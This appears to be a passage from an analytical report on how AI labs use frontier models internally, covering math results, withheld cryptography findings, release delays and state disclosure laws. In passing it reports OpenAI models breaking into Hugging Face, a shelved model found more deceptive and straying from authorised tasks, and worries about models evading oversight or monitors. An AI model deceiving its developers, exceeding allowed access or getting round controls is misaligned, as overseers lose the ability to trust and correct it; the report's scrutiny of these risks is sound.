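People continued to direct the search, encouraging the groups to try different approaches and then using Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others. The group that succeeded had received such help and had about 10,000 agents working at once. OpenAI also replaced the model partway through with a version that had trained for longer. The agents found the proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first ones started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. The proof describes a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

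The agents did the mathematics, but people chose which problem to concentrate on, when to abandon the others and when to share ideas between groups. OpenAI says the later prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so its staff were passing ideas between groups rather than supplying them. An automated researcher would also have to make these management decisions, which AI researchers make all the time, for instance when they stop one line of experiments and give its computing power to another.

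The agents also built on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that both OpenAI and its rivals relied heavily on a strategy that Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba had been developing since Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral thesis. The two mathematicians combine an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, so that the total breaks down. In their version the outside force became badly behaved as well, whereas the prize problem requires a smooth one. The remaining step was to find layers that made the flow break down while keeping the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. No person had managed the last step, so the agents' achievement is real, but it is better evidence that a model can complete a promising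 research programme than that it can start one.

The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent one another 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 of them had shared the work equally, each would have written 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages.

The same model needed far less computation for most of the results that OpenAI released on 6 October than for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI puts the average at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours of ChatGPT Pro uses between 1 million and 20 million tokens. On that estimate, OpenAI could have produced roughly 6,500 to 130,000 average October results with the tokens it used on Navier–Stokes.

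The October average can mislead too. One of the most important results in the release concerns the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have a real part (one of the two coordinates of a complex number) of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously been able to rule out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. OpenAI says that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean that it needed much more than three hours. The average is therefore probably a poor guide to how long the release's most impressive theorem took.

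Few of OpenAI's own researchers, let alone its customers, will ever set 10,000 agents on one question, so the Navier–Stokes proof overstates what people normally get from the model. The typical October result is a better guide to that. The proof may still understate the most the model can do, because the run stopped when it succeeded and the model was still in training. Noam Brown of OpenAI called the run a "very expensive process" in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, but added that the cost of running AI tends to fall. If it does, research teams could come to request searches on this scale routinely.

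### Successes and failures

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, in 372 groups, and that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. Developers rarely disclose how many problems they gave a model. If each group counts as one problem, the success rate was 372 / 4,000, or about 9%.

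Counting all 372 problems in the release as successes is generous. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of them completely and special cases of another 27%. Complete solutions therefore number about 234, or 6% of the problems posed. Even that rate is astonishing for major open problems, and a few years earlier it would have been zero. But a mathematician who scrolls through hundreds of proofs could easily conclude that the model usually succeeds, when it failed on about ten problems for each one in the release.

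OpenAI had been less forthcoming in August. It called the ten results from Astra "a selection" but didn't say how many problems it had chosen them from. Willison noticed the omission the same day. Brown gave a partial answer in a comment that appears in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, saying that OpenAI had tried other major problems, including Millennium Prize problems, without success but had not spent much on each.

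Brown's remark also makes the failures harder to interpret. A model that fails after a short attempt might succeed with ten times as much computing, and OpenAI's next model used far more computing to solve a Millennium problem a month later. The 9% is best understood as the success rate for one set of problems at one level of effort, not as a limit on what the model could do if the company put more effort into a particular problem.

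The choice of problems matters at least as much. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) object that famous results are not chosen at random. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers, selected 200 of the papers at random and took one conjecture from each. They gave these conjectures to public OpenAI models with no hints about the mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol went first, a more powerful version of Sol tried whatever was left, and GPT-6 Astra Pro went last.

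The public models produced 70 claimed counterexamples and 55 claimed proofs for the 200 conjectures, which would settle more than 60% of them. The first attempt at a typical conjecture cost about a dollar. Another copy of each model reviewed the answers and accepted 84% of them, or just over half of the 200 conjectures. Comparing that share with the internal model's 9% would absurdly suggest that the public models are better.

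This is because most of these conjectures were much easier than OpenAI's, and some failed on trivial cases. Jenne's team had a model classify the counterexamples from the first two rounds that had passed review. About 60% were "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have had them on a standard list of things to try. One answer refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element. Another used a graph with one point, and the model itself labelled it a "literal counterexample". The people who posed those conjectures had probably forgotten to exclude the trivial cases. No human experts checked the answers, so the true rate of useful results could be much lower.

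Success rates also vary between OpenAI's announcements. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with the 45% in an earlier announcement. A company can report almost any percentage by choosing easier or harder problems, so the list of failures would be more informative. It would show whether the model fails mostly in certain subjects or on problems that need a new concept, and therefore where it might fail as a researcher.

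Outsiders know little about how OpenAI obtained the successes either. It published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. For the others, outsiders can't tell whether the prompt simply stated the problem or included a useful hint. About 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs within days of the release, and those proofs are correct whatever the prompts contained. The rest depend on ordinary checking. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. But correct proofs aren't enough to judge how good the model would be at AI research. For that, outsiders need evidence about the whole process, including the failed attempts.

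Announcements are also likely to be unrepresentative for a more general reason. Companies gain little from publicising a result that any subscriber could have got from a public model, so they mostly publicise their newest models' best results, while staff who use those models also see them fail.

### Findings that the companies keep back

Some discoveries are too useful to attackers for a company to publish. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them "in recent months", while testing unreleased models.

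The companies said that the public was in no immediate danger and that the findings do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods that use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had promptly told the government what they found. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

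It is reasonable to believe the two companies even without the details. Both are hurrying to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, a change they had expected to take several years. They would have little reason to rush if they were exaggerating for publicity. The US National Security Agency also urged an immediate transition three days before the companies' statement, and the companies say its announcement referred to their discoveries.

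In July, Anthropic had treated a similar discovery very differently, describing two attacks in detail in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended for use once quantum computers arrive. The other works against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, which scrambles data in repeated rounds. Neither attack affected any system in use. According to Willison, Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens for the work and told the model in its prompts that the researchers were not looking for low-hanging fruit.

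OpenAI's August results also included one on cryptography. The model proved that a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is hard to solve even approximately. The problem is related to post-quantum cryptography, so its difficulty is reassuring for defenders.

Companies have strong reason to publish their most impressive results in pure mathematics first. In cryptography, the more consequential a discovery is, the less likely they are to publish it. Before December, anyone relying on published work would have concluded that AI could damage experimental schemes and shortened ciphers but not the cryptography people actually use. That conclusion was already out of date at two companies, but outsiders can't tell for how long because the companies won't give the dates.

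Unlike the theorems about fluids, the cryptography work also has a security purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test this ability so that they know what their models can do before release and defenders have time to act. A developer could therefore use a strong model for mathematics solely for security reasons, without aiming to build better models or impress anyone.

Ordinary employees may not be able to use all of the best model's abilities either. Both companies are adding safeguards to their internal models as well as their commercial ones, to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

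Commercial secrecy, as in Anthropic's redactions to METR's report, has a similar effect on AI research. The discoveries that would best support the internal-use explanation are among those the public is least likely to hear about.

### How long outsiders wait for the models

The delay between internal use and public release is easiest to measure for Astra. OpenAI announced the ten results from an internal version on 1 August 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 33 days later. The true delay was longer, because the model had to find the proofs and people had to prepare the manuscripts before the announcement.

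| Internal model | First known use | Public release of it or an equal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Olympiad model | July 2025 | An equal probably by February 2026 | Up to about 7 months |
| Astra | By 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | At least 33 days |
| Model in training since 28 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Possibly GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 2 to 3 months, if it is an equal |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the planned October release | No release |

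The release in September didn't give the public everything that OpenAI had. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Astra had reached what OpenAI calls a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. The company planned to limit Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. For most customers, the wait for those abilities therefore continued past the release date and lasted longer than 33 days.

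It is harder to say when the public got a model as good as the Olympiad one. In July 2025 OpenAI said that its techniques would carry forward, but that "nothing with this level of capability will be released for a while", according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. The article suggested cost as a likely reason, since the model probably needed far more computing than OpenAI could offer ordinary users. GPT-5 came out the next month without the new methods. By February 2026 the public GPT-5.2 Pro could prove a couple of the First Proof lemmas, so it was probably at least as good as the Olympiad model at Olympiad problems. That is an inference from a different test, and the public may have had an equally good model well before then.

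The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof is the most important case and the least clear. On 6 October, 35 days after the agents started work, OpenAI had not released it and said it was "working to responsibly release" it. The company called it only an "internal frontier model", so it is difficult to match with a product. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, is the obvious candidate for a released model of equal ability. But even a model with similar ability might perform far worse for a customer without 10,000 agents or a team of mathematicians to redirect them.

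AI developers don't release every model they build. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story of September 2026, covered OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks that people had authorised. Those are good reasons to keep a model from customers, and they would also make it risky to use for research. But staff may still be able to use a model after its release is cancelled, so shelved models can add to the difference between what a company has and what it sells.

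In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. He also said that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Its researchers will therefore have a new model for that work after two weeks, while the public has no release date. Amodei gave safety as the reason for both measures, and Anthropic presumably still intends to sell the models later. Until then, they will mainly be used inside the company and by any outsiders it gives access to.

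## What can outsiders find out about internal use?

Outsiders know roughly how heavily OpenAI and Anthropic use their models in research because both have chosen to publish some figures. No US state law requires them to. New laws in California and New York require regular reports about internal models, but these concern catastrophic risk and go to officials in confidence.

### Why a model's release can be too late

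Most product rules apply when a product reaches the public. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) cites crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which suit products that mainly endanger the buyer. An AI model can do harm before anyone buys it. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased.

Outsiders who wait until a model's release to look for self-improvement are also looking late. If a new model is mainly used to help build the next one, much of that help may come before the public sees either model. OpenAI began training the model that solved Navier–Stokes six days before it released GPT-6 Astra.

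Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them, so many of the benefits and risks will arise there. They define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They worry that a misaligned system working on AI research could pass its faults to its successors, and that a few people inside a company could gain great power without anyone outside noticing. They propose regular reports on internal systems, along with outside evaluation or oversight.

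How well tests at release reflect internal capability depends on how far internal models are ahead of public ones. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model one month ahead could handle tasks about a fifth longer, so the tests would be only slightly out of date. A model seven months ahead could handle tasks almost four times as long, which would make the tests badly out of date.

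### What the GPT-6 Astra system card reports

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model, usually published when the model comes out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a short section on internal deployment, mostly about security. After the Hugging Face incident and early signs of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and restricted access to them. It monitored all work in which Astra used tools, with alerts to people who could stop it. Staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent only after it had passed alignment tests and then gone through a period of restricted use.

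This is useful information about safety, but the section leaves out how many staff used Astra and what they used it for. OpenAI also published the card late, almost four weeks after it tightened security around Astra on 7 August.

The section on self-improvement is more helpful for judging what OpenAI thinks matters in AI research. In the most realistic test, Astra had to debug 41 problems that came from OpenAI's research experiments and had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. It scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. OpenAI considers debugging important because bugs waste computing power and delay researchers in testing ideas.

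The other four tests also involve practical AI work:

- writing fast kernels for OpenAI's own hardware
- speeding up the training of a small language model
- improving an existing model within five hours, using one chip
- solving 72 data-science and machine-learning problems

For the small language model, the score is the fraction of training time saved. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the starting program does. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that the test doesn't show that a model can design and run training at the largest scale.

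None of the five tests requires Astra to prove a theorem. Mathematics appears only in the five-hour test, where half of the tasks are to make a small model better at school or competition mathematics. This is modest evidence that OpenAI doesn't regard skill at proofs as central to self-improvement. But OpenAI may have left proofs out because it already tests them elsewhere, or because debugging is closer to what its researchers need each day.

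Outsiders can't repeat the debugging test without OpenAI's private experiments, or the kernel test without its hardware, so they have to trust the company's choice of tests and its reading of the results. OpenAI describes the results as a lower bound because better prompts or longer runs might reveal more ability.

### The thresholds for speeding up AI research

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the largest developers have each set thresholds for AI that automates AI research. When a model reaches one of these thresholds, its developer is supposed to apply stronger safeguards.

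In the April 2025 version of its safety policy, OpenAI set its "High" threshold at a model as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The "Critical" threshold was fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

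Anthropic's 2025 policy had one threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher one for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also distinguished a model that substantially speeds up AI development from one that could replace any team of Google's AI researchers at about the same cost.

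Three days after publishing its judgement that Astra was below High, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. The two statements are compatible, because an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer. But OpenAI's researchers were already relying heavily on agents, and outsiders can't tell how close the company was to reaching High.

The difficulty is largely that the High threshold describes an effect on the company's researchers, while the system card reports test scores. Fixing 32 of 41 bugs doesn't translate directly into the value of an assistant. Someone at OpenAI has to judge how the two relate, and they have far more evidence than the public does.

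### What the American laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, but the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

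A company therefore does not have to publish a transparency report on a model that only its own staff use. OpenAI could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved in September, internally without ever publishing one. An unfortunate side effect of Anthropic's pause on general releases is that the company can use new models in research without having to publish reports on them, unless it also gives them to selected customers.

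Other parts of SB 53 do cover internal use. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews risks before it decides to use a model "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

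"Catastrophic risk" here covers only single incidents that contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A developer could meet these duties in full without reporting how much of its research its models do, or how much of that work is mathematical.

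The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them. The state will publish an annual report from 2027, but it will cover safety incidents, using anonymised and combined data.

Legislators had considered making more of this public. Stanford Law School's (2025) analysis of the August 2025 draft lists a provision on "internal use assessment publication". The provision was gone by September, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) includes its removal among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, other business groups wanted amendments, and Anthropic supported it. The committee didn't record who had asked for the internal assessments to be confidential.

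New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 use much of the same wording. The Illinois law (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0538*) requires developers' frameworks to address risks from internal use. Large developers must also submit periodic summaries of their assessments, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the Illinois law's dates and penalties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

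| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Public framework covers internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the state accepts | Periodically |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

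New York also exempts the internal-use reports from public-records requests. But from 2028 its officials must publish an annual report that can include anything they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models. They could use it to describe internal use in general terms, provided they don't reveal trade secrets or create security risks.

Independent audits are the main addition in the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules for internal models, which outsiders can't do by reading the published framework. The law also sets requirements for publishing audit results.

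Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and both states' reporting forms include a question about whether internal use was involved. However, most types of incident qualify only if they involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. No injuries from the Hugging Face break-in are publicly known, so it might not have qualified.

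### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring companies to report what they use their models for. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes the code's requirement that model reports cover a model's past and expected uses, including any part it plays in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models".

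Taken literally, that includes using Claude or Astra to build a successor. But the code doesn't specify how detailed the description must be, so one sentence about staff using the model for coding and research might be enough. The public may not see even that sentence, because the AI Act requires disclosures directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

The code also lists the ability to automate AI research among its sources of systemic risk. But the AI Act, the law behind the code, may not cover a model used only inside the company that developed it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* treats this as an urgent open question and finds that the code refers only indirectly to internal deployment for AI research. The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and a company might argue that an unreleased research model qualifies.

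### Asking for more, and the objections

Charnock and colleagues propose much more specific disclosures. Companies would report what share of their internal computing for running models goes to internally deployed models, what kinds of task those models do, and whether they typically work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Companies would also report how many of the changes to their training systems a human expert reviews.

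Charnock's team counts a model as internally deployed if staff use it for sensitive work such as AI research, whether or not the model is public. This is sensible, because counting only unreleased models would have removed Astra from the figures on the day of its release, even if OpenAI's researchers went on using it as before.

Companies have reasonable objections to these disclosures. Reporting a change in computing use could reveal a new training run long before the model is released, and describing a new use might give competitors the idea. Details of safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model get past them. Disclosing a large shift towards internal use could also push competitors to automate their own research faster. Some of the suggested tests are also difficult and expensive to run.

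Charnock and colleagues answer that companies could publish broad summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements. Some information could become public after a short delay. To limit the burden, companies would report test scores after each major model update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

These are good answers to the worries about secrecy and cost. Developers already run many such tests for their system cards, and a company with the money to run 10,000 agents on one proof can afford a quarterly report. Confidential access can also improve security. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

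The worry about a race is harder to answer, because even a broad summary could alarm a competitor. Charnock's team would share such figures only with regulators and trusted outsiders if publishing them might make the race worse. That would leave the public with little more information than it has now. The team also concedes that companies might face some unavoidable embarrassment if outsiders find their internal practices worrying.

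Even these disclosures might not reveal much about mathematics. The suggested kinds of task include coding, research assistance, evaluations and producing training data, and a researcher might need mathematics for any of them.

### Proposals to track and slow internal use

In its September post on research use, OpenAI wrote that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It promised to keep publishing even without such a law, while protecting security and proprietary information. Fortune called the post "unusually granular", and it is more informative than anything SB 53 requires companies to publish.

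A legal duty to report would make it harder for a company to stop reporting when its numbers became awkward. The duty would also need to use common measures. OpenAI has published the value of its researchers' agent use, while Anthropic has estimated the share of research work that Claude leads. Neither figure can be converted into the other, so we can't use them to tell which company has automated more of its research.

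In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed a law that would go further than reporting, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Evaluators inside a lab could see evidence that the company would never publish, which answers much of the secrecy objection. The public would still depend on what the evaluators were free to report, as with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

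The waiting period is the only part of these proposals aimed directly at internal research use. Anthropic's own trial version is much shorter, at 14 days, and applies only to capabilities research. Outsiders would find it hard to check that the company keeps to it, because they don't know when a model is ready and the same debugging session might help with both safety and capabilities.

A delay may also achieve less than its length suggests. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so the number is very uncertain.

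A restriction can lose much of its effect when the computing it frees goes to other models, as OpenAI's experience in August shows. On 7 August, OpenAI limited its Astra-class models to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI also found signs in staff accounts that the spare computing was put to other uses.

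Outsiders can also use these percentages to work out figures that OpenAI didn't state directly. Before the change, the other models must have been using almost three times as much computing as the Astra class, so Astra had about a quarter of the total in the work that OpenAI analysed. The total then fell by only about 2%. Outsiders can learn a lot about a company's research from a few well-chosen figures, even if the company discloses none of its methods.

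### The figures that would help to settle the question of motive

The most useful missing figure is the share of training computation that goes to mathematics, especially in reinforcement learning. It would show whether a company makes a special effort to improve its models' mathematical ability or gets most of that ability from other training. Outsiders would need the figure for several successive models, because OpenAI's priorities seem to have changed in 2026.

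Companies could also break down their research computing by purpose, separating training, experiments, staff use and public demonstrations such as the Navier–Stokes run. For staff use, they would have to record mathematics separately within each kind of task. For example, a company could label a derivation as mathematics even when it was part of fixing a training run, and record whether anyone used the result.

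Suppose a company devoted a fifth of its reinforcement learning to mathematics, but its researchers hardly ever used its models for mathematics. Direct use in research would then be a poor explanation for that choice. The company might still expect mathematical training to make its models better at experiments, so outsiders would also need the results of any internal tests of whether it does.

None of the American laws requires these figures, and the European code doesn't specifically call for them. If OpenAI or Anthropic sells shares to the public, US accounting rules will require it to report its total spending on research and development, but not how much of that went to mathematics. Even complete figures would show what a company did rather than why. The best evidence of its reasons would be planning documents from when it chose the training tasks, which are among the papers a company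 is least likely to publish.
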